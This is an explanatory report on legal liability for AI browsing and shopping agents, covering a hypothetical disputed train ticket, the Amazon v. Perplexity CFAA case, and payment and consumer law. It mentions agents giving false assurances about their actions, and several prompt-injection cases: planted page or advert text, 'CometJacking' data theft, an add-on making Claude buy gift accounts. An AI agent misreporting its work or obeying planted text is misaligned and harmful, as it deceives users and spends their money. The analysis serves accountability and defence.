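Sites also have to decide which identities to trust, and many leave that decision to Cloudflare, although the signing protocol requires no prior relationship between developer and site. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* objects that developers must apply to Cloudflare's list, meet its policy and generate enough traffic to stay on it. Biometric Update reports that Cloudflare's directory has more than 800 bots and agents and is growing by about 50 a week, so it is open to more than a few large companies, but a new agent with a dozen users could still struggle to qualify. Cloudflare also plans to require evidence that operators act against abusive users, which is sensible for accountability but will be harder for small companies to provide.

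### A disputed train ticket

Suppose a user asks a cloud agent to buy a Friday ticket from Leeds to York, but the railway issues one for Saturday and the user says she never approved it. She may be right, or she may have approved the wrong date without noticing. The agent may have misclicked, or text planted in the page may have steered it. Someone else may have used her account. Four parties could have relevant records.

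| Who | Likely records | What they could establish | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Her request, the agent's messages, her reply to any approval question, a visible log of actions if the product has one | That she asked for Friday, and what the agent told her | Whether the agent's account of its actions was true |
| Developer | Prompts, screenshots, proposed and executed clicks, approvals, model version | When the date changed to Saturday, and whether the user approved it | Possibly why the model chose it; everything, if the developer kept no logs |
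| Railway | Login, time, internet address, signature, submitted form | That her account ordered a Saturday ticket, and which company's agent was used if the request was signed | What she had asked for and approved |
| Payment company | Amount, merchant, time, card, result of any identity check | That her card paid the railway, and perhaps that she passed a check | Usually the travel date, and who chose it |

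The railway's and the payment company's records may both be correct, but they only show that the card paid for a Saturday ticket, which nobody disputes. The user's chat history shows that she wanted Friday. Someone needs the developer's log to find out what happened between her request and the purchase.

If the log contains a screenshot of the approval question showing "Saturday", followed by the user's yes, the user probably missed the mistake. If the software never asked, the fault lies with the confirmation step. If the agent clicked on Friday and the next screenshot shows Saturday selected, the agent failed to check its work. An attack is harder to establish because text planted in the page's code may not appear in any screenshot, so the developer would also have to save the text the model received. The railway might not be able to supply the planted text, since an outside advertising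 network may have delivered the advert that contained it.

The software's record of an agent's actions is better evidence than the model's own account. Given the false assurances in the *AgentTell* experiments, a message such as "I've booked your Friday train" is weak evidence that the train was booked. Staufer and colleagues found that 10 of the 30 agents in the Index offered detailed action traces with visible reasoning, and another six showed only summarised reasoning without detailed traces of tool use. Comet had a visible trace, so an agent can be hard for a website to recognise and still leave its user a fairly good record.

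If the agent instead ran in the user's own browser and didn't sign its requests, the railway's records would look the same as if she had bought the ticket by hand. She could choose the wrong day herself and blame the agent, and the railway would have no evidence against her. If the agent really had made the mistake, she could prove it only through the developer or a log on her own computer. Who pays for the ticket depends on contracts and payment rules as well as on this evidence.

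A better record would connect the approval to the order. The developer's software could record that the user approved one ticket for Friday at a stated price, sign that record, and send it to the railway with the purchase. The railway could then reject a Saturday order that came with a Friday approval before taking any money. Meunier and Major's draft allows agents to sign extra information about their intent but doesn't define a format for approvals. Rijo reports that Visa and Mastercard have built payment protocols for agents on the same signing system, so the companies that would have to exchange such records already have some of the technology. The railway would still have to rely on the developer's account of what the user approved, and a developer with a faulty confirmation step could sign a false record.

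Such a note would also contain much less private information than a full log. Screenshots of a booking may include the user's address, travel plans and other open messages, and a developer that keeps them for years may attract thieves. But customers can dispute card payments months after the purchase. If the developer deletes its screenshots after 30 days and a customer complains on day 60, it may be impossible to tell a misclick from an attack.

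## Has the user or the developer accessed a website when an agent clicks?

The only American appeals court to rule on the question has decided that the user accesses the site, at least when the agent runs in the user's own browser. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, ruled on 4 August 2026 in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, the company behind the Comet browser. The ruling is preliminary and concerns only two anti-hacking laws. The court based its decision on Comet's requests to Amazon coming from the user's computer, so the ruling doesn't settle who accesses a site when an agent browses from the developer's cloud. Amazon has since rewritten its complaint, and by 1 December a trial judge had let part of it go ahead.

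### Amazon's complaint

Amazon says it warned Perplexity at least five times from November 2024, according to *US court blocks Perplexity's AI shopping bot from Amazon* (2026). In August 2025 Amazon put up a technical barrier against Comet, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got around it. Amazon sued in San Francisco on 4 November 2025, demanding that Perplexity stop Comet from making purchases on Amazon's site, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025).

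Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and stay on the public parts of the site, as Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State, Federal Law* (2026) explains. Perplexity's Comet worked inside customers' signed-in accounts, and Amazon alleged that Comet was disguised as Google Chrome. Amazon told the court that other companies with AI agents had respected its right to control access, according to MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*.

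Amazon's complaint also raised security concerns. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* says the complaint cited "CometJacking", an attack that hijacks Comet's assistant to steal data, and a report that Comet had followed a phishing email and asked the user for banking details. In a letter sent four days before the lawsuit, Amazon (2025) objected that Perplexity's terms gave Perplexity broad rights to collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them safe. The letter also accused Perplexity of deliberately evading Amazon's attempts to identify Comet, and so interfering with its efforts to manage security risks. Amazon has a reasonable point, because a shop can't apply extra checks to an agent's use of an account if it can't tell that an agent is using it.

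Perplexity replied that users' credentials stay on their own devices, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). Perplexity also argued that Amazon was mainly protecting its advertising. It wrote in a filing that "AI agents don't have eyeballs" to see Amazon's adverts, according to Marketing Brew's *What the Perplexity-Amazon lawsuit could mean for digital advertising* (2026). Amazon denied this and said its reputation would suffer when customers missed cheaper products or faster delivery.

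Perplexity's suspicion is plausible, since Amazon earned $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025 and has its own shopping assistants. But a commercial motive wouldn't by itself defeat Amazon's claim, just as a shop can have the right to turn a visitor away even if its reason is selfish.

### The March injunction

Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law, and its California counterpart, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA). According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a company can win a civil claim under the CFAA only if it proves that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer, without authorisation or beyond what it was authorised to do, and obtained information by doing so. The company must also have lost at least $5,000 within a year.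 Amazon said it had spent more than that on tools to block Comet.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, which applies while the case continues. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon" (quoted in NDTV Profit's *Amazon Wins US Court Order Blocking Perplexity's AI Shopping Bots*). She also found that customers' private account information went to Perplexity's servers, according to Courthouse News. She ordered Perplexity to stay out of password-protected parts of Amazon's systems and destroy its copies of Amazon's data.

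Her distinction between the two kinds of permission came from *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision about a company that used people's Facebook accounts with their consent. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarises the rule. A site may revoke another company's access even if users have shared their passwords with that company, and a company that continues after a cease-and-desist letter is accessing the site without authorisation. The general principle makes sense, just as a bank can refuse to let a customer's friend into the vault even if the customer has lent the friend the key to her safe-deposit box.

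The injunction never took effect. Chesney suspended it for a week so Perplexity could appeal, and the Ninth Circuit then paused it for the whole appeal, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on 17 March.

### The arguments on appeal

Perplexity argued in its 1 April brief that the injunction would let internet platforms use criminal laws to block competing technology that their own users had chosen to install, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* (2026). Several outside groups supported Perplexity. In *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), filed with Mozilla, EleutherAI and others, the digital-rights group EFF argued that Perplexity itself did not access Amazon's computers. Mozilla makes a browser, so it had some commercial interest in the outcome. The ACLU and the Knight First Amendment Institute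 asked the court to reverse the injunction in their joint filing, *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026).

Amazon called Comet "a textbook violation" of both laws (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Urges 9th Circ. To Uphold Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). At the hearing on 11 June, one judge worried about the "unintended consequences" of upholding the injunction under a decades-old law (Riley, 2026, *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI*).

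### How the Ninth Circuit reasoned

The three-judge panel lifted the injunction on 4 August because it thought Amazon was unlikely to win. Judge Milan D. Smith Jr. wrote the opinion, which goes roughly as follows:

1. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. "Whoever" means a person or an organisation, and Comet's assistant is "a tool, not a person".
2. To access a computer is to enter the computer system itself.
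3. When a user asks the assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots on the user's machine and sends them to Perplexity's servers. Those servers send back instructions on how to navigate the site.
4. The user's browser makes every request to Amazon. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.
5. The user, with the tool's help, is therefore the one who accesses Amazon.

The panel decided that Perplexity didn't access Amazon's computers, so it didn't need to decide whether Perplexity was authorised to. Chesney's distinction between the customer's permission and Amazon's therefore still stands as a principle, although it didn't help Amazon against Perplexity on these facts.

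The first step, calling the assistant a tool, doesn't establish whether the customer or Perplexity is using it. The court answered that question by looking at how the requests travel, so steps 3 and 4 are the important ones.

The panel's answer, that the customer is the one using Amazon, is reasonable but easy to dispute. If a customer clicked through the site while a friend gave directions over the phone, the customer would clearly be the one using it. With Comet, Perplexity does much more than give directions. The customer states a goal, Perplexity's servers choose the steps, and its software carries them out on the customer's computer. But the customer also installed the software, signed in to her own account and gave the order, which supports the panel's answer.

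The panel still had to explain why *Power Ventures* didn't control the result. In that case, the company's own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's machine. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) adds that the earlier decision was mainly about authorisation and assumed, with little analysis, that the company accessed Facebook's servers. The panel could therefore address access without overruling *Power Ventures*.

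The panel found a closer match in *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a 2022 trial court decision about a browser extension. The extension passively collected data that Meta had already sent to the user's computer, and the court held that this wasn't access to Meta's servers. Comet's assistant is far more active, since it navigates the site and places orders, but with both products, the developer's servers didn't communicate directly with the website.

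The panel also invoked the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. It worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to prosecution for browsing with an AI assistant. This is a good reason for caution, but it is slightly at odds with the ruling. Perplexity would have been the natural defendant if it had been the one accessing the site, but the panel treated users as the ones accessing it, which directs any remaining claim towards them.

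Amazon's claim under the California law failed for the same reason, even though that law defines access more broadly. According to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the panel looked for the person "accessing or causing the access". Amazon could argue that a company whose servers choose each click is causing the access, so this part of the ruling seems more open to challenge than the federal part.

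An injunction also depends on the harm each side would suffer. The panel found Amazon's evidence weak and abstract because it rested on the possibility that the assistant would not pick the best price or product. The panel also found the security concerns unconvincing. It wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

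Amazon asked for a rehearing in August. MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026) says the company argued that website owners are best placed to guard against "rogue actions" by agents, and that the panel should have deferred to the trial court's findings of fact. The Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

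### The case since September

The lawsuit continues because the appeal was only about the temporary order. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint. According to Constantin (2026), *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, it accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. This is still only an allegation, but if Amazon could prove that those servers contact its site directly, it would remove the fact on which the August ruling depends.

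At a hearing on 20 November, Perplexity asked the trial court to dismiss the new complaint. The judge indicated that at least one claim, about "Perplexity employees doing the tinkering", might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). Such a claim could avoid the main obstacle in the appeal, because an employee who opens Amazon's site to test Comet is a person accessing it on Perplexity's behalf.

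*Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported on 1 December that the judge had trimmed the lawsuit but allowed the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed. Those claims may have survived because the assistant works differently on those devices, with more of the browsing done on Perplexity's side. This is a guess, though it would fit the Ninth Circuit's focus on how the requests travel. Surviving a motion to dismiss means only that a claim would be valid if the alleged facts were true, and Amazon still has to prove those facts.

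### When the agent runs in the developer's cloud

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT Work's cloud browser to buy a train ticket from Leeds to York, and the railway's computers are in California. The request now comes from OpenAI's computer, while the user's machine relays nothing and may even be switched off. The ruling on Comet doesn't establish who has accessed the railway's site here, and no appeals court has decided a case like this one.

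There is a good argument that OpenAI has accessed the website when its agent clicks. OpenAI's systems contact the site directly, as the defendant's did in *Power Ventures*. Its model also chooses the clicks, and its software performs them on a machine OpenAI controls. Cooley warns that agents carry more legal risk when they don't use the user's computer as a relay, and says greater control by the developer could also change the result.

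There is also an argument that the user has accessed the website. Someone who rents a computer in a data centre and uses it to sign in to Amazon is surely the person accessing Amazon, whoever owns the machine. The assistant is not a person, whether it runs in the cloud or on a laptop. EFF summarised the Comet ruling as holding that users operate the tool, and they might be said to operate a cloud agent too. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman recalls the *Cablevision* case, where a company stored television recordings remotely but the court treated the customers who pressed the button as making the copies. However, that was a copyright case, and a customer who presses "record" leaves the company far less to decide than a user who asks an agent to find a cheap train.

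Even if the developer is the one accessing the site, it violates the CFAA only if it lacks authorisation, which depends on what the site's operator has done to keep the developer out.

| Situation | Where the requests come from | Position under the CFAA, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent in the user's own browser, built like Comet in the August ruling | User's computer | The user accesses the site, on a preliminary ruling |
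| Cloud agent reading public pages | Developer's computer | Probably lawful whoever accesses them |
| Cloud agent in the user's account, with no objection from the site | Developer's computer | Who accesses it is open; lack of authorisation would be hard to show |
| Cloud agent in the user's account, after the site has told the developer to stop | Developer's computer | Open, but closest to *Power Ventures* and riskiest for the developer |

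In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, the Ninth Circuit held that collecting publicly available data is not access without authorisation under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A cloud agent could therefore look up a railway's public timetable with little risk under the Act. Signing in to a customer's account after the railway has sent a cease-and-desist letter would be much riskier.

Meta's Muse comes close to that last situation. It browses from Meta's machines, and Meta declined Amazon's request to remove Amazon from the product. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' credentials, while Meta says Muse can't see passwords. Constantin reports that Amazon responded by blocking Muse and citing its Conditions of Use. A lawsuit under the CFAA would teach both companies more about cloud agents, but a block is quicker and doesn't risk another bad precedent for Amazon.

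Developers now have better protection under the CFAA when their agents run locally rather than in the cloud, even though local agents have wider access to the user's accounts and are harder for websites to recognise. If a product can use either a local or a cloud browser, as Google's Gemini Spark can, who counts as accessing the website might even depend on which browser it opened for the same task. Developers may be tempted to route requests through users' machines for legal reasons alone.

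### What Amazon can still claim

The panel said it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and it left contract and tort claims open. It also didn't rule on a separate fraud provision of the CFAA, which Amazon hadn't pursued on appeal, according to HaystackID.

A developer can win under the anti-hacking law (the CFAA) and still be liable for breaking a website's user agreement. The data company hiQ won its CFAA argument against LinkedIn, but the trial court later found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping the site and using fake profiles. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ, according to Ropes & Gray.

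Amazon may have a harder time with a contract claim against Perplexity. Amazon's customers agreed to its Conditions of Use when they opened their accounts, but their agreement doesn't automatically bind the company whose browser they use. Amazon might have to show that Perplexity accepted the terms itself, perhaps through its employees' accounts, or wrongly encouraged customers to break them. Goldman suggests that courts may now look more closely at what agent developers do to help their users, and that a developer could cross "some undefined and currently invisible line" and become the one legally responsible. He expects litigation over this to be expensive and the results to be inconsistent.

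### What it means for users

If the user is the one accessing the site, the user may also be the one breaking its rules. The panel noted in a footnote that Amazon can still control access through its terms of service. According to the message that Muse's users saw in September, an unauthorised agent "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed". The most likely consequence is a blocked purchase or a closed account, since suing individual shoppers would cost far more than it recovered and would annoy other customers.

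Criminal liability looks unlikely for a customer who uses an agent in her own account, given how firmly the panel wanted to avoid it. But the panel didn't hold that such a customer is always authorised. A user who helps an agent get around a technical block after receiving a clear warning is in a weaker position than one who never knew the shop objected. Goldman worries that if every site can set its own contractual limits on agents, people will have to check whether they are allowed to visit a site before sending an agent there.

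The ruling fits less well when the agent does something its user never asked for. The CFAA covers only intentional access. Suppose hidden text in an advert sends a local agent from the railway's booking page into another account. The user didn't intend to open that account, the agent isn't a person, and on the panel's reasoning the developer hasn't accessed anything. The attacker who planted the text might be liable, if anyone could find them, but otherwise there might be nobody to hold legally responsible. Amazon's complaint didn't raise this problem because it was about customers who wanted Comet to shop for them.

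A user who accesses a site through an agent doesn't necessarily have to pay for the agent's mistakes. Whether she can get a refund for a Saturday ticket the agent bought by mistake depends on payment rules, contracts and consumer law, which the Ninth Circuit didn't consider.

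## Who bears the loss when an agent does the wrong thing?

The user usually bears the loss, at least when the mistake is small. In the United States, a purchase made by a user's software generally binds the user, and payment law protects users from thieves much better than from their own agents' errors. OpenAI and Anthropic also make users responsible for what their agents do. A user whose agent pays a thief has a better claim, but it is unsettled whether such a payment counts as unauthorised. A business that uses an agent on its customers' accounts will normally have to repair any damage itself. No court seems to have decided a case about a computer-using agent's mistaken purchase or hijacked payment, so lawyers have to reason from older rules.

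### What users agree to

On 13 November 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets dots pay for things, and updated the terms that cover them. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make users responsible for the actions dots take and the content dots share on their behalf. Users must supervise a dot as closely as the task requires, give it "appropriate purchase guidance", monitor their accounts, and promptly report errors to their bank or payment provider. OpenAI doesn't promise to correct those errors.

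In their general terms, the companies also limit what a user could recover from them. The table compares OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) with Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which were still current in July 2026.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty | None | None |
| Losses excluded | Indirect ones, such as lost profits or data | All, including direct ones |
| Cap on total liability | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |
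| Who must cover outsiders' claims against the company | Business users only | Every user |

These limits apply only as far as local law allows, and OpenAI has separate terms for people in Europe. For someone who pays $20 a month, the caps are $240 and $120. If an agent sent $5,000 to a thief, either cap would limit recovery to less than 5% of the loss. A $60 train ticket is below both caps, so the obstacles to recovering the money are the lack of any warranty and, with Anthropic, the exclusion of direct losses.

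Anthropic's last clause is the harshest. If Claude damaged a stranger's website and the owner sued Anthropic, the company could ask the user to pay the damages and legal fees, even if the user had not been careless. A court might well refuse to enforce the clause against a consumer, but the user would first have to contest it there.

OpenAI's American users also give up class actions and agree to arbitration, unless they opt out within 30 days. They can still use small claims court, which suits a dispute over one ticket. The ban on class actions matters more, because a fault that costs 100,000 users $60 each does $6 million of damage, yet no single user has a reason to pay an expert to investigate it.

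### What deployers take on

A business that builds an agent on another company's model accepts a longer list of duties. Google recommends isolation, site lists and logs. Its newer models also have seven safety policies, which stop the agent or require a person's approval before actions such as making a payment, sending a message, opening an account or accepting legal terms. The business can switch off some of these policies.

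That guidance could matter in court, even though it isn't a promise to the business's customers. A travel agency that disabled the payment policy, or shipped Google's sample code without adding a real approval question, would struggle to show that it took reasonable care. The same documents also count against Google. Its *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* lists clicking the wrong button, irreversible actions and data theft among the model's known failures, so it could hardly claim that it didn't foresee them.

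Deployers get little in return. OpenAI promises to cover its business customers for some intellectual property claims over the model's output, but not for other kinds of claims. An agency whose AI agent cancelled the wrong booking would not be covered. Products in beta are excluded even from the intellectual property cover. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, quotes a clause from OpenAI's business terms under which OpenAI has "no liability" for beta services. Large customers may be able to negotiate better terms.

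### The agent buys the wrong ticket

Suppose a user in Massachusetts asks for a Friday ticket and her agent buys a non-refundable $60 ticket for Saturday. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) mentions a similar real case, in which a shopping bot bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees.

She could ask the railway to cancel the sale, but the law mostly favours the railway. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a model law that every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, which enacts part of UETA, two parties' software can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what the software did. The federal E-SIGN Act also recognises such contracts if the software's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. In their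 official comments, UETA's drafters described an electronic agent as a tool and thought that whoever uses it should generally be responsible for the results.

UETA has an exception for errors. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 10* lets an individual escape a transaction if she made an error in dealing with another person's electronic agent and had no chance to prevent or correct it. She must also report the error promptly, return what she received and not have benefited from it. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) and the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* both treat this exception as protecting people whose own shopping agents gave them no chance to correct a mistake.

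That reading would help her, but it fits the text badly. The exception covers a person who makes a mistake on someone else's system, whereas here the user's own software made the error. Under that reading, the railway would also lose a sale because OpenAI or Anthropic had left out a confirmation step, which the railway had no way of knowing. And if the railway's site displayed the order for review before payment, the railway would argue that it had offered a chance to correct the date, even though only the agent saw the order.

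Consumer Reports' *Empowering Consumers with Personal AI Agents* suggests another way to undo an agent's mistake under UETA. A shopper and a retailer could agree on a security procedure, such as a spending limit for her agent, and she could reverse the transaction if the retailer failed to apply it. A spending limit would help if the agent bought a $6,000 ticket, but not if it bought a Saturday ticket that cost the same as the Friday one she wanted.

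Outside UETA, contract law sometimes releases a person from a mistaken contract if the other side knew or had reason to know of the mistake. Courts can apply this rule narrowly to software. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate, and Singapore's Court of Appeal let the trades stand. It considered what the programmer knew when he wrote the software, long before the mistake. A railway that routinely sells Saturday tickets has even less reason to suspect a mistake. If the developer had sent the railway a signed record of the user's approval for Friday, the railway would have had reason to know of the mistake, and the user might win.

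Retailers also face some risk. Total Retail's *Agent Provocateur* points out that it is unclear whether showing an agent return policies and similar terms, such as "non-refundable," counts as showing them to the customer.

She can turn next to her bank, as OpenAI's terms direct. Debit cards and bank transfers come under Regulation E, which treats a transfer as unauthorised only if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit. She bears the loss whether the agent is treated as her tool or as the developer acting for her. If the agent is merely her tool, she started the transfer herself. If the developer counts as the person who started it, she gave the developer access, and under the official commentary she is fully liable even if the developer exceeds her instructions, until she tells the bank to stop allowing its transfers. The Center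 for Data Innovation, a think tank, also concludes that the rule gives her no right to dispute the purchase, and wants the federal consumer finance regulator to update it.

A credit card charge is authorised even if the authority was only implied or apparent, and courts have been strict with people who lend their cards. In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), a man let a business associate use his card for up to $500. The associate charged about $5,300, and an Alabama court held the cardholder liable. Cardholders can also dispute charges for goods that they didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed, but the railway delivered exactly what the agent ordered.

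Riedl and Desai are more optimistic, and expect that the bank can often use a chargeback to reverse a purchase the agent had no authority to make. Card networks' rules, which are contracts among banks and merchants, can be more generous to customers than the statutes. But a chargeback moves the loss to the railway, which did nothing wrong and will have a reason to block agents if this happens often.

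ChatGPT Wallet may make chargebacks harder to win. Each approval creates a record of the purchase, which Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* suggests could help with later disputes. If an agent buys a train ticket for the wrong day, that record would help the railway at least as much as the user, because it proves that the user approved something. OpenAI says that users keep their cards' usual protections, for example when an item arrives faulty, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet That Allows AI Agents To Pay For You* (2026). That example doesn't cover the wrong-day ticket, which isn't faulty.

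Her remaining option is a claim against the developer. To win in negligence, she would have to prove that the developer owed her a duty of care and that its breach of that duty caused her loss. Most states also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses. A claim for misleading advertising looks better. If the developer promised that its agent always asks before paying, she would have to prove only that it made the promise, that the agent didn't ask, and that she lost $60. According to Chargeflow, which sells dispute software to merchants, Federal Trade Commission head Andrew Ferguson warned companies in September 2026 not to use agents to shield themselves from blame.

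In the EU, consumers can return most goods bought online within 14 days without giving a reason. This lets them undo many agent mistakes without anyone proving fault, but the rule doesn't cover train tickets.

### The agent pays a stranger

Planted text could make an agent send the user's money to a thief. Search Engine Journal relays the case of a cybersecurity expert in California who found charges on his card after installing an add-on for Claude. He said the add-on told Claude to buy gift accounts using the digital wallet on his computer. This is one man's account, reported secondhand, but it shows how such a loss could arise.

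The thief is liable for fraud, but the user can recover her money from him only if he is found. The website that displayed the text usually isn't liable, because Section 230, a federal law, protects American sites from liability for what other people post. The user's best chance of getting her money back is therefore through her bank.

| | Debit card or bank transfer | Credit card |
|---|---|---|
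| Agent buys the wrong ticket | Probably authorised, so the user pays | Probably authorised, with some rights to dispute the goods |
| Planted text makes the agent pay a thief | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Most the user can lose if the payment was unauthorised | Generally $50 if she reports it within two business days, $500 within 60 days of her statement, more after that | $50 |
| Who must prove that it was authorised | The bank | The card issuer |

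Under Regulation E's commentary, a payment is unauthorised if a thief makes it with a card or password obtained by fraud. The rule generally doesn't protect someone who is tricked into sending the money herself. A payment caused by prompt injection fits neither case exactly, because the thief never holds the password and the user never decides to pay him.

The bank will argue that she gave the agent authority to pay, and that fooling an agent is like fooling a person. She will answer that the thief started the payment by controlling her agent, without her authority and with no benefit to her. Her argument seems better, partly because Regulation E doesn't let a bank increase a customer's liability because she was careless. Her argument is much weaker if she approved the payment with a fingerprint, because the case then looks like an ordinary scam.

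Journal du Net's *OpenAI dévoile ChatGPT Wallet aux abonnés ChatGPT Pro américains* reports that ChatGPT Wallet accepts only credit cards. This puts its users under the more protective set of rules.

If the agent gives away data instead of money, there is no payment to reverse. A negligence claim against the developer would face the same obstacles as before, and in federal court the user would also have to show a concrete harm, which is difficult if nobody has yet misused the data. European data protection law is more favorable to the user. It allows compensation for distress as well as financial loss, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that the company in charge of the data has to prove that its security was appropriate. The user would still have to show that the developer, not the user, was in charge of the data.

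### The agent damages a customer's account

If a travel agency's AI agent cancels a customer's whole trip while changing her seat, she can claim against the agency for breach of contract without knowing which click went wrong. She has to prove only what the agency agreed to do, that it didn't do it, and what that cost her.

Courts tend not to excuse businesses that blame their computers. In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), a federal appeals court held an insurer to a policy that its computer had mistakenly reinstated after an accident. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot had told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. These cases concern simpler software, but it is hard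 to see why an agency should be treated more leniently because its software can operate a computer interface.

The agency will usually bear the loss, because recovering the money from the model provider would be much harder. The agency would have to show that the provider broke a promise, and the provider promised little. If the agency had also ignored the provider's guidance, it would be partly to blame for its own loss.

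The customer could try suing the provider directly. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge in California let a job applicant proceed with a lawsuit against the maker of hiring software, on the theory that employers had delegated part of their hiring to it. The ruling came early in a discrimination case, and it is unclear how far its reasoning would apply to a cancelled holiday.

### What the new European directive adds

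The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including cloud software, placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but it would help very little in these three cases. It provides compensation for death, injury, damaged property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for work. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or breaches of privacy by themselves, so it excludes the wrong ticket, the stolen money, the leaked data and the cancelled trip.

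It would cover an agent that deleted someone's family photographs, and its rules for that kind of loss are strong. The claimant has to prove a defect, the damage and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless. The developer can't exclude its liability by contract, so a $100 cap would have no effect. The developer is also no less liable if a hacker exploited the defect. If the fault lay in a model the developer rented, the model provider could also be liable, as the maker of a defective component.

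An agent on sale before the deadline stays under the older rules until an update changes it substantially. These products change often, so that may happen soon.

### Proving fault without the documents

Safety documentation matters most in a negligence claim, because the claimant has to show what a careful developer would have done. Published test results supply a standard. For example, Anthropic's results for its Chrome extension show how much good safeguards can achieve, so a claimant could ask why another developer lacked comparable safeguards. But if that developer hasn't published an attack success rate, the claimant can't show that its agent is worse than Anthropic's.

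The person seeking compensation also has to prove causation. Kolt (2025) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that imposing liability depends on being able to see what an agent did, and that AI agents could in principle keep better records than human agents. In practice, those records may not exist. The AI Agent Index found that for many enterprise agents, it is unclear from public information "whether monitoring for individual executions exists" (quoted in Digital Commerce 360).

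An American court can order a developer to hand over test results and logs, but someone has to pay lawyers to request them and experts to read them, and nobody will do that over a $60 ticket. A developer that discloses nothing is therefore quite well protected against small claims, even if its agent is bad.

Riedl and Desai see an incentive in the other direction, arguing that good practice can protect a company from liability. In their example, eBay spent almost $20 million a year on trust and safety and won when the jeweller Tiffany sued it over counterfeits. The example is encouraging, but the comparison is loose because eBay was defending itself over what other people sold, whereas an agent's developer would be defending its own product. The protection also only matters to a developer that expects someone to sue.

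The EU's directive changes the incentive where it applies. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the developer refuses, the court must presume the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that a defect is likely. The European Commission proposed similar help for negligence claims over AI, which could have covered some financial losses, but abandoned the proposal in 2025.

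A developer that never tested its agent has no test results to disclose, but that shouldn't excuse it from liability. The risk of prompt injection has been public knowledge for years, so failing to test for it is some evidence of carelessness.

### Does approving a purchase make it the user's fault?

A confirmation step strengthens the case against the user. UETA defines an electronic agent as software that acts without review by an individual, so a user who taps a button to approve an order has arguably made an ordinary contract and can no longer blame the software.

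Whether this is fair depends on what the screen showed her. ChatGPT Wallet displays the items, the total price and the card before asking for a face or fingerprint scan. The scan proves who approved the purchase, but not that she read the screen. If the screen included "Saturday", she could have caught the error within seconds, and she was the only person who knew she wanted Friday. If it showed only one adult ticket for $60, she approved the price but not the day.

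Users also check less carefully over time. If an agent gets one purchase in 200 wrong and its user approves four a week, she will see about one wrong order a year, and few people check the 200th order as carefully as the first. Anthropic calls approval fatigue "a serious issue", according to Help Net Security. More accurate agents make it worse, because users who rarely find an error have less reason to look for one.

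Having agents ask for clarification more often doesn't solve the problem. The law that governs human agents sometimes requires them to ask, but Kolt notes that asking has drawbacks and can undermine the point of delegating.

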